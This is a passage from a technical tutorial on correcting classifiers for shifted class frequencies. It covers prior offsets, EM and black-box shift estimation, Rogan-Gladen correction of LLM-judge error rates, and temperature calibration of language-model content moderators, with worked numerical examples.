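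| Dataset | Imbalance | No correction | Counted prior | Effective prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 77.02 | 78.29 | 79.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 82.31 | 83.82 | 84.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.87 | 92.61 | 92.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 43.39 | 48.68 | 49.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47.58 | 52.93 | 53.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 64.34 | 65.85 | 65.95 |

The effective prior won every time, but by at most 1.14 points, and the counted prior had already supplied most of the gain.

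The effective prior is more useful for models whose training already included a correction. On ImageNet, subtracting the counted prior from such models lowered their accuracy, as expected from correcting twice. Subtracting the effective prior removed only the remaining bias. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 200, where accuracy rose from 80.75% to 85.77%. Correcting models published by other groups added between 0.22 and 1.67 points.

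Bhat and colleagues prove that their adjustment is optimal only in the weak sense that the average corrected prediction matches the target class frequencies. A model that predicted those frequencies for every input would also meet this criterion. The proof also uses a fixed normalizing factor for each input, whereas softmax recomputes it from the model's imperfect probabilities, so in practice the match is only approximate.

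Memorizing the training data causes another problem. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) notes that if a model predicts every training label correctly and with complete certainty, its average predictions equal the label counts. The effective prior then adds no information beyond those counts, even if the model favors common classes on new inputs. Averaging over held-out data avoids this, but estimating a rare class's prior accurately takes a lot of data.

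*Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) learns the prior during training and lets it vary with the input. Unlike a constant offset, the resulting correction can change how inputs are ranked. In the linear version, the correction merges into the final layer's weights and adds no computation.

Language models learn word frequencies in a similar way. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) examines a fixed bias that these models add just before computing the logits. The bias favors common words, and removing it makes the generated text more diverse.

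### Imposing a distribution that someone wants

On the moderation platform, the new prior is the actual share of harmful messages, 2%. The equal priors behind the balanced error are chosen, since nobody supposes that all species are equally common. The same formula applies in both cases, but a correction to the actual frequencies is wrong if its probabilities don't match what happens, while a chosen distribution has to be judged by whether it serves its purpose and what it makes worse.

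Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, applied the formula to news recommendations. A recommender trained to predict clicks may show too little of what editors consider important. They adjusted each article's score by adding the logarithm of its category's target share divided by that category's current share, then applied softmax. They averaged the model's predictions over all users to get the current shares, much as one estimates an effective prior. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled the mix of original and corrected recommendations.

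The data came from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* and covered more than a million users and eight article categories. One target, the editorial distribution, matched the category shares in editors' curated lists of candidate articles. The other gave every category an equal share. KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, measured the distance from the target.

Across everyone's top ten articles, the offset reduced the divergence from the editorial target from 0.277 to 0.054 when the system picked the highest-scoring articles, and to 0.003 when it sampled articles according to their probabilities. CaliRec, an older method that builds each user's list to match the target, reduced it only to 0.241. But CaliRec did better for individual users, reducing their average divergence from 3.80 to 0.50, while the offset with the highest-scoring articles reduced it only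 to 3.42. The offset brought the newspaper's recommendations as a whole close to the editors' mix, but one reader might still have seen mostly sport and another mostly crime.

The editorial target also improved AUROC for predicting clicks, while the equal-shares target generally lowered it. AUROC can change here because it compares articles from different categories, which receive different offsets. The earlier result that a constant offset leaves AUROC unchanged applies to different inputs scored on the same class.

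Kruse and colleagues make the label shift assumption that the mix of users and articles within each category stays the same. Strictly, the mix of users would then have to change along with the categories. They keep the actual users, so the method only approximates the target. Over the full list of candidates the approximation was very good, with a divergence of 0.0002. But the corrected probabilities are no longer forecasts of clicks, because doubling an opinion piece's probability to meet an editorial target doesn't make readers twice as likely to open it.

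### Unequal costs of errors

A decision about a message depends on how bad each kind of mistake is as well as on how likely the message is to be harmful. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of leaving up a harmful message and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of flagging a harmless one, with no cost for correct decisions. If $q$ is the corrected probability of harm, flagging has the lower expected cost when

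$$(1-q)\,C_{\text{false}} < q\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

or, in log-odds, when

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{false}}} > 0$$

The relative harm of misses and false alarms therefore acts as another offset. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the offset is +2.30, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 50% to 1/11, or 9.1%. The company should then flag the messages that score 15.5%, since 490 false alarms do less harm than 90 misses that are each ten times as bad. The total offset to the original log-odds is −3.89 + 2.30 = −1.59.

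The company should use the cost offset to make the decision but leave it out of reported probabilities. Including it would raise the message's reported probability of harm from 15.5% to 65%, although only 15.5% of such messages are harmful.

The cost ratio can also vary from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank that earns 2% on a legitimate card purchase but loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds 40%, but a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds 3.8%. The bank needs a different offset for each amount, even though the fraud model stays the same.

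Elkan also proved a formula for building the costs into the training data instead. If a learning method decides at 50%, you can get the effect of a 9.1% threshold by keeping only a tenth of the harmless examples. But he found that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

That approach needs good probabilities, but not at every score. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that when the costs and class frequencies are known, the scores only need to fall on the correct side of one threshold. When the frequencies are uncertain, the scores have to be calibrated over the range in which the threshold might lie. If between 1% and 5% of the platform's messages are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm,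 the threshold on the original score lies between 91% and 66%. Calibration errors outside that range won't change any decision as long as the scores stay on the correct side of it.

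## Estimating the new class frequencies without labels

The offset for the moderation platform depends on the share of messages that are harmful, which is 2%. The company could estimate this share by labeling a random sample, but 500 random messages would contain only about ten harmful ones. Unlabeled messages cost far less, and the classifier can score as many as the company likes.

Counting the cases a classifier flags gives the wrong class frequency. Suppose a classifier looks only for the phrase from the earlier example, which occurs in 45% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones. After training on balanced data, it assigns a 90% probability of harm to messages with the phrase and 36.7% to the rest. Among 10,000 messages on the platform, it flags the 580 that contain the phrase. That is 5.8% of messages, almost three times the true share of 2%. The count can also be too low. When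 the pneumonia detector flagged 5% of patients in January, Lipton and colleagues suspected that even more were ill, because the detector was trained on data in which pneumonia was very rare.

Two methods can recover the true share. Both assume label shift, and both need a classifier that does better than chance.

### Correcting and averaging in turn

Correcting each message's probability requires the new prior, which can itself be estimated by averaging the corrected probabilities. Saerens and colleagues start from a guess at the new prior and alternate between the two steps. This is a case of expectation-maximization (EM), a general way to fit a model when part of the data, here the labels, is missing.

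The first guess, $q^{(0)}(k)$, is the training prior $p(k)$. Round $s$ applies the correction for a known prior to each of the $N$ unlabeled inputs, with $q^{(s)}$ as the new prior, and averages the corrected probabilities $q^{(s)}(k \mid x_i)$:

$$q^{(s+1)}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q^{(s)}(k \mid x_i)$$

The table shows the first two rounds for the phrase classifier.

| Round | Prior going in | 580 messages with the phrase | 9,420 messages without it | Average, the next prior |
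|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90.0% | 36.7% | 39.8% |
| 2 | 39.8% | 85.6% | 27.6% | 31.0% |

The estimate falls to 6.9% after ten rounds and 3.5% after 20, and it settles at 2%. It falls slowly because most harmful messages don't contain the phrase, so the classifier has little evidence to use. The neural networks that Saerens and colleagues tested on an artificial problem needed at most five rounds.

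Each round raises the likelihood of the unlabeled data, which up to a constant is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_k \frac{q(k)}{p(k)}\,p(k \mid x_i)$$

Saerens and colleagues warned that the EM procedure might get stuck at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) ruled this out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* by proving that the function EM maximizes is concave, so any maximum it reaches is global. Standard optimization software can also find this maximum directly, without EM's alternating steps.

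### Solving for the frequencies

The other method uses only the classifier's decisions. If a share $q$ of the platform's messages is harmful, the phrase classifier flags 45% of that share and 5% of the remainder:

$$0.058 = 0.45\,q + 0.05\,(1-q)$$

The solution is $q = 0.02$, in a single step. Lipton and colleagues call the general version Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), and they note that epidemiologists had a forerunner of it by 1966. For any number of classes it is a system of linear equations:

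$$\mu = C\,w$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the share of unlabeled inputs that the classifier assigns to class $i$. The confusion matrix $C$ comes from held-out labeled data, and its entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of examples that the classifier assigns to class $i$ and that truly belong to class $j$. The unknowns are the ratios $w_j = q(j)/p(j)$. With the harmful class first, the phrase classifier gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.058\\0.942\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.225 & 0.025\\0.275 & 0.475\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\end{pmatrix}$$

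and the solution is $w_1 = 0.04$ and $w_2 = 1.96$. Their logarithms, −3.22 and +0.67, are the offsets that Bayes' rule gave for a known rate of 2%.

The system has a unique solution only if $C$ is invertible. With two classes, this means the classifier must flag harmful and harmless messages at different rates. With more classes, no class's pattern of predictions can be a weighted mixture of the others' patterns. The labeled data must also contain every class that occurs in use. An inaccurate or biased classifier can still meet these conditions.

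Near-failures of invertibility matter too, because they magnify sampling noise. Lipton and colleagues prove that with $n$ labeled and $m$ unlabeled examples of $k$ classes, and with high probability,

$$\lVert \hat w - w \rVert^2 \le \frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how far $C$ is from being uninvertible. For two equally common classes, a perfect classifier has a $\sigma_{\min}$ of 0.5. The phrase classifier's is about 0.18, which makes the bound eight times as large. The theorem also requires $n$ to exceed $80 \log n/\sigma_{\min}^2$, or about 26,000 labeled messages in this case. It therefore shows how the error shrinks with more data and a better classifier, but it is too loose for planning a sample.

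Noise can even produce negative estimates. If by chance only 4.5% of a small sample contained the phrase, the estimate would be −1.25%. BBSE sets negative ratios to zero.

### Checking that something changed

If label shift holds and $C$ is invertible, the class frequencies are unchanged exactly when the classifier's predictions have the same distribution as before. Lipton and colleagues therefore test for a change in class frequencies by comparing predictions on held-out training data with predictions on new data, using any standard test for whether two samples differ. The phrase classifier flagged 25% of its training messages and flags 5.8% on the platform, a difference any such test would detect. On images of handwritten digits, the test performed nearly as well as one that used the true labels.

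Saerens and colleagues instead compare the likelihood of the new data under the old class frequencies and under the estimated ones. If the frequencies have not changed, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are classes. In their artificial problem, the test detected the change in all ten repetitions at each of eight shifted frequencies and gave no false alarms when the frequencies stayed at 50%. Correcting unnecessarily in that unchanged case lowered accuracy only from 87.0% to 86.9%.

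Neither test can confirm label shift. If gamers join the platform and many of their harmless messages contain the phrase, the share of flagged messages changes and both tests detect it, even though the share of harmful messages may not have changed.

### Which method is more accurate

EM treats the classifier's scores as true probabilities, so errors in the scores lead to errors in its estimate. Suppose the phrase classifier gave messages with the phrase a 95% probability of being harmful, even though only 90% of such messages in training were. EM would then estimate 8.5% instead of 2%. BBSE would still estimate 2%, because it uses only the classifier's decisions, which haven't changed.

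With good scores, EM usually does better than the confusion-matrix method. When the true share was 20%, Saerens and colleagues' EM estimates were 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders, while the confusion-matrix estimates were 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. Those networks were small. Larger modern networks are often overconfident, and Alexandari and colleagues found that EM beats BBSE on them only when the scores are calibrated. They first calibrate the classifier on held-out data, then average the calibrated scores on the same data to get the old prior, and then run EM.

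The second step is meant to make EM return the old prior when the class frequencies haven't changed, which they prove happens only if that prior equals the classifier's average score. This step can't replace calibration, though. For the phrase classifier with the inflated score, it lowers the estimate only from 8.5% to 7.4%. A temperature alone tends to leave some classes' average scores too high and others' too low, so the best results came from methods that also fit an offset for each class.

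In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove that the likelihood estimate converges to the true frequencies if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from scores, is invertible. The full list of class probabilities has to be calibrated jointly, and calibrating each class separately isn't enough. They also show that BBSE is roughly the likelihood method applied to scores calibrated with the confusion matrix. This calibration is coarse because it gives every message with the same predicted class the same probabilities, whether its original score was 51% or 99%. With finer calibration, the likelihood method's mean squared error was between half and a tenth of BBSE's, depending on the size of the shift.

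*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) introduces LEIP, which starts with the classifier's most confident predictions because they are the most likely to be right. LEIP counts the classes in these predictions and uses the counts as a first prior. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, correcting each prediction with the current counts and adding the resulting top class to them. Finally, it corrects every prediction with the finished prior and counts the classes again. LEIP uses only the top class after each correction, so it can tolerate errors in the exact probabilities.

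They compared it with EM and with RLLS, a version of BBSE that pulls the estimated ratios towards 1 to reduce noise. The table gives the mean squared error of the ratios, in thousandths, for CIFAR-10 images under the strongest shift they tested, with 2,500 labeled images for calibration. Simply counting predictions gave an error of 50.1.

| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
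| Temperature | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Temperature and class offsets | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| A scale and an offset per class | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Better calibration cuts EM's error by a factor of 16 but hardly helps the confusion-matrix method. The order in the first two rows is less certain than it looks because it can depend on how the old prior is calculated. These results use average scores, as Alexandari and colleagues recommend. The LEIP experiments found that label counts worked better when scores were poorly calibrated, enough to put EM and LEIP ahead of RLLS. Alexandari and colleagues had instead found that label counts could make EM harmful without class offsets. When good calibration isn't possible, it is worth trying both average scores and label counts.

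More accurate frequency estimates didn't reliably improve the classifiers. Under the strongest shift, correcting the outputs raised accuracy slightly but made the balanced error substantially worse. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. One reason is that a small change in the prior often changes few decisions. If the moderation company estimated the frequency at 3% instead of 2%, the threshold on the original score would move from 98% to 97%, which affects few messages. A precise estimate matters more when the frequency is itself the result, as in a report on how much abuse a platform carries.

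Estimates of the new class frequencies also need error bars. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) replaces BBSE's single estimate with a probability distribution over the possible frequencies, which accounts for uncertainty in the confusion matrix. The model also links similar classes, such as cars and buses, so that the estimate for a class with few examples can draw on data from similar classes. Kimura proves that the error shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. A poor choice of links adds a bias that fades as data accumulate.

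### Frequencies that keep changing

The share of harmful messages may rise during an election and fall afterwards. Tracking such changes as they happen is the problem of online label shift. A simple approach is to apply either method to a moving window of recent messages and update the offset each time. EM can start from the previous window's estimate, so it needs fewer rounds.

A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but slower to reflect changes. Suppose the platform receives 10,000 messages a day and the harmful share climbs steadily from 2% to 4% over ten days. With BBSE and the phrase classifier, a one-day window gives an estimate that has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points and lags the true share by 0.1 points. A ten-day window cuts the standard error to 0.2 points but increases the lag to 1 point. Three days is a reasonable compromise, with a standard error of 0.35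 points and a lag of 0.3 points.

Errors in the confusion matrix don't average out over time. If the classifier actually flags 6% of harmless messages instead of the assumed 5%, every estimate is about 2.5 points too high. Estimated changes are still almost right, because the same error affects the estimates before and after the change. A platform with an imperfect confusion matrix can therefore trust the trend in its estimates more than their level.

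### The same equation for a language-model judge

Developers often have one language model, the judge, grade the responses of another. Suppose the judge marks responses that contain some bad behavior. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of that behavior and $p$ the rate that the judge reports. The judge's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of bad responses it marks, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of good responses it leaves unmarked. The reported rate combines correct marks and false alarms:

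$$p = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\theta + (1 - Sp)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is the two-class case of BBSE. For the phrase classifier it gives (0.058 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.45 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, as before.

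The uncorrected rate can be badly wrong even with a decent judge. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% gives a rate of 33% when the true rate is 5%, because it wrongly flags 30% of good responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this judge overstates any rate below 75% and understates any rate above it.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. With $n$ judged responses, and with $m_1$ bad and $m_0$ good responses that people have labeled, its variance is approximately

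$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

The variance's denominator is the square of $J = Se + Sp - 1$, known as Youden's index. A judge that flags good and bad responses at the same rate has a $J$ of 0. As $J$ approaches 0, the correction divides a small, noisy difference by a very small number. Cutting $J$ from 0.6 to 0.1 multiplies the variance by 36 if the numerator stays the same.

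Even a moderate $J$ can leave a rare behavior hard to measure. For the phrase classifier, with 10,000 unlabeled messages and 500 labeled messages of each kind, the estimate of 2% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Uncertainty about the specificity accounts for 94% of the variance, so labeling more harmless messages would help, but adding a million unlabeled ones would barely change the error. Under a rule that Lee and colleagues derive for dividing the labels, the judge that reported 33% needs about 3.5 labeled good responses for each bad one.

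### When the corrected rate is better

Lee and colleagues simulated the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged responses and 200 labeled ones. The 95% confidence intervals around the corrected rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except near the few true rates at which the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel.

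They then had GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of chatbot responses on which people had already voted. The correction reduced the average bias in the win rates of all six models tested. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate closely matched models.

For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, they prove that the correction reduces bias once the number of labels is large compared with $2Se/(2Se-1)^2$, where $Se$ is the sensitivity. That quantity is 2.8 at 90% accuracy and 110 at 55%. The total error can still increase if the noise added by the correction outweighs the reduction in bias.

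It may be better to skip the judge. People who label responses to measure the judge's errors could instead label a random sample of the test responses and count the bad ones. With unlimited judged responses and a judge that is 90% accurate on both kinds, the corrected rate is more precise than this simple count only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 2%, the corrected rate has seven times the variance of the simple count. If the judge is less than 85% accurate, the corrected rate is never more precise. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues compared in this way was good enough for the chatbot comparisons, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

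Another correction, prediction-powered inference, combines the human count with the judge's ratings. It measures how far the judge's average exceeds the human average on the labeled responses, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the rest. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples, provided the labeled responses are a random sample of the same data.

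Adding the error measured on labeled data to a new estimate can be far off when the true rate differs between the two datasets. On balanced training data, where 50% of messages are harmful, the phrase classifier flags 25%, so it undercounts by 25 points. Adding those 25 points to the 5.8% it flags on the platform gives 30.8%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 2%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the true rate differed between the labeled and test data. The Rogan-Gladen formula needs only the classifier's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, which is the two-class form of label shift.

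Those two rates can differ between the models under evaluation. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw judgments put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. A tuned form of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

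Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with its uncertainty, before relying on any correction. A $J$ near zero, or a clear difference in $J$ between models, is a reason to weaken the conclusion. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and their values of $J$ were not clearly different, but the shared correction still produced a lead for Qwen that didn't exist.

### A judge that flagged nothing

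*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language-model judge scored each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

With $p = 0$, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is $Sp - 1$, which is zero or negative. If the gate does better than chance, the estimated defect rate is therefore at most zero, however many defects the gate misses. Zero flags in 100 conversations puts an upper limit of about 3.7% on the gate's flag rate, but doesn't limit how often the agent makes a mistake.

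This happened because the gate was designed to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It ignored the judge's quality scores. Its $J$ was effectively zero for the defects that the readers found, so its failure rate could not be used to estimate how common those defects were.

In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate passed all 220 conversations, so no reweighting of its verdicts could recover the defect rate. A new gate that used the notes would give an estimate that could be corrected, once people had labeled enough conversations to measure the gate's errors.

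## Correcting confidence with a temperature

Before correcting an overconfident classifier for a new class prior, one has to calibrate it. The simplest way is to fit a temperature.

### Fitting the temperature

The first step is to set aside labeled examples that played no part in training. For a temperature $T$, the average log loss on $n$ such examples is

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$$

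where $p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives the correct class at that temperature. The best temperature is the one with the lowest loss.

Suppose the moderation classifier gives a score of 90%, or log-odds of 2.197, to 1,000 messages held out from its balanced data, and 675 of them are harmful. The log loss is 0.819 at temperature 1, 0.645 at 2, 0.631 at 3 and 0.640 at 5. Temperature 3 gives the lowest loss and turns 90% into 67.5%, the observed share of harmful messages. Real messages have many different scores, and the same temperature is applied to all of them. At temperature 3, a score of 99% becomes 82% and a score of 60% becomes 53%.

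Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum. At the minimum,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k p_T(k \mid x_i)\, z_{i,k}$$

The left side is the average logit of the correct class, and the right side is the average expected under the model's own probabilities. They also show that log-probabilities work as well as logits, which helps when a service returns only probabilities. They suggest requiring the temperature to be at least 1, because otherwise it can fall to zero on a small calibration set with no errors.

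The last step is to check ECE and a proper score on fresh data. A proper score has its best expected value when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Examples are log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between probabilities and outcomes. ECE alone isn't enough, because a very high temperature can make it look perfect. If half the messages are harmful, forecasting a 50% chance of harm for every message gives an ECE of zero, but the log loss is 0.693, worse than at temperature 3 in the example.

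### The results that made the method popular

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible corrections on the leading image networks of 2017 and on several text classifiers. The table gives ECE in percent for some of their tests.

| Dataset | Classes | No correction | Temperature | A scale and an offset per class | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
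| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| Bird species | 200 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | Did not converge |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 |
| Reuters news | 8 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so its poor results come from overfitting. On CIFAR-100, it has to fit 10,100 parameters with only 5,000 validation images. When each class had its own scale, the fitted scales were nearly equal, which suggests that one scale was enough for these networks. On the Reuters data, there was little calibration error to correct.

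"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" explains the overconfidence this way: once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. Late in one training run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same test images got worse, because the network's probabilities became less reliable even as it classified more images correctly.

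### Temperature first, then the offset

Suppose the moderation company has fitted its temperature of 3 and now wants to correct for a platform where 2% of messages are harmful, which takes an offset of −3.892. The order of the two corrections matters. For a message with a score of 90%:

| Order | Log-odds after first step | Log-odds after second step | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then offset | 0.732 | −3.159 | 4.1% |
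| Offset, then temperature | −1.695 | −0.565 | 36.2% |

The reason is that a temperature applied second also shrinks the offset:

$$\frac{\ell + b}{T} = \frac{\ell}{T} + \frac{b}{T}$$

With a temperature of 3, only a third of the offset remains. That would be the right correction for a platform where 21.5% of messages are harmful.

The temperature comes before the offset because the company fitted it on the old data, where it corrects the classifier's exaggerated log-odds. On those data, 67.5% of messages with this score are harmful, which Bayes' rule converts to 4.1% at the new frequency. The offset comes from the class frequencies and isn't exaggerated, so there is no reason to shrink it. If the company has enough labeled messages from the platform, it can use Platt scaling, which fits the scale and the offset together, and has no need to choose an order.

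### Language models as moderators

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Each model chose between "A" (flag the content) and "B" (don't flag it), and Hu calculated its log-odds from the probabilities of the two letters. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. In the table, false alarms are the share of harmless items that the model flags, and misses are the share of harmful items that it doesn't flag.

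| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 19% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 15% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 40% | 10% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 10% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 85% | 8% |

All six models were overconfident, and the temperature cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Five of them may have little room left to improve, because with about 700 test items, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 by chance.

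A temperature never changes a model's top choice, so the false alarms and misses stay the same. Llama-3.1-8B still flags 85% of harmless items, which also keeps its ECE high. Its error rates imply that about 52% of its decisions to flag are right, compared with about 66% of its decisions not to flag. A temperature high enough to correct its confidence when it flags an item makes it underconfident when it doesn't.

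An offset would suit this model better. When Hu swapped the letters so that "B" meant flag, the model's false alarms on one benchmark fell from 97% to 33%, while its misses rose only from 0% to 3%, so much of the overflagging there came from a preference for "A". Retraining can also help. A version of the same model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning had 17% false alarms and 21% misses.

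These are older open-weight models, and their temperatures may not suit newer ones. Newer commercial models can also be harder to correct. Hu could not fit a temperature to GPT-5.4-mini this way because OpenAI's service doesn't provide the probabilities of the model's answers. The alternative is to prompt a model to put its confidence in words.

### Deciding when not to answer

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the question to a person. How well this works depends on how reliably correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee.

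Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it assigns 60% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to withhold. If it assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, it is overconfident by almost 39 percentage points on average, but withholding answers below 98.5% confidence removes all 40 wrong answers and none of the right ones.

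Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, tried to correct a badly overconfident model with a temperature. They had trained the model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards for correct answers only. They tested it on medical exam questions, where it stated its confidence as a number. They converted each stated confidence $s$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, and fitted a temperature to the log-odds. The best temperature was about 48, which turned a stated confidence of 100% into 62%.

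That temperature isn't comparable with Hu's because it depends on where confidence was capped. A confidence of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so a finite temperature can lower it only if it is first capped just below 100%. The 62% implies a cap within about one part in ten billion of 100%. With a cap of 99.9%, a temperature of about 14 would also have lowered the confidence of those answers to 62%.

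The goal was to find a confidence threshold above which at least 75% of the model's answers would be right, but no threshold achieved this before or after the correction. Even the answers with the highest stated confidence were right only 66.6% of the time. The correction changed their confidence to 62%, but the same answers still ranked highest, so the accuracy of that group did not change.

Luo and colleagues therefore trained a model to rank its answers. During training, confident answers received a larger reward when right and a larger penalty when wrong. On the medical test questions, the model met the target with 78.9% accuracy (30 of 38), but it answered only 3% of the questions. A model trained for calibration answered 1.4% and got 72.2% of those right (13 of 18). These are too few answers to establish which method is better on the medical test.

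A larger comparison on general-knowledge questions gives stronger evidence. The model trained for calibration had an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the model trained for ranking. But when each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, the model trained for ranking got 57.2% right and the model trained for calibration got 50.4%.

Hu found a similar mismatch among the moderators. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs before any correction, but sending the less confident half of its decisions to human reviewers lowered the error rate on the rest only from 32% to 25%. For Gemma-2-9B, whose ECE was higher, the error rate fell from 17% to 8%.

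Calibration is still useful for choosing a threshold. If a model's confidence is calibrated, answering only when it is above 80% keeps the error rate on those answers below 20%. Without calibration, finding a threshold that achieves this error rate takes labeled data.

### Errors that one temperature can't correct

Temperature scaling fits one temperature to all the calibration data, so that temperature can suit some kinds of input poorly even when new inputs come from the same mix. Before any correction, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.039 on one of Hu's benchmarks and 0.446 on another, where it missed 94% of harmful items. Any temperature high enough to fix the model's confidence on the second would make it badly underconfident on the first. Reporting ECE separately for each class and topic reveals such problems.

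Overlap between classes causes a different problem. Some photographs could show either of two similar bird species, so the right forecast is 50% for each. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes has memorized one species for photographs like these and gives the other 999 classes equal logits. The best temperature lowers the first species to 50% but divides the remaining 50% equally among the other classes. The second species therefore gets 0.05%, the same as an unrelated class such as "truck".

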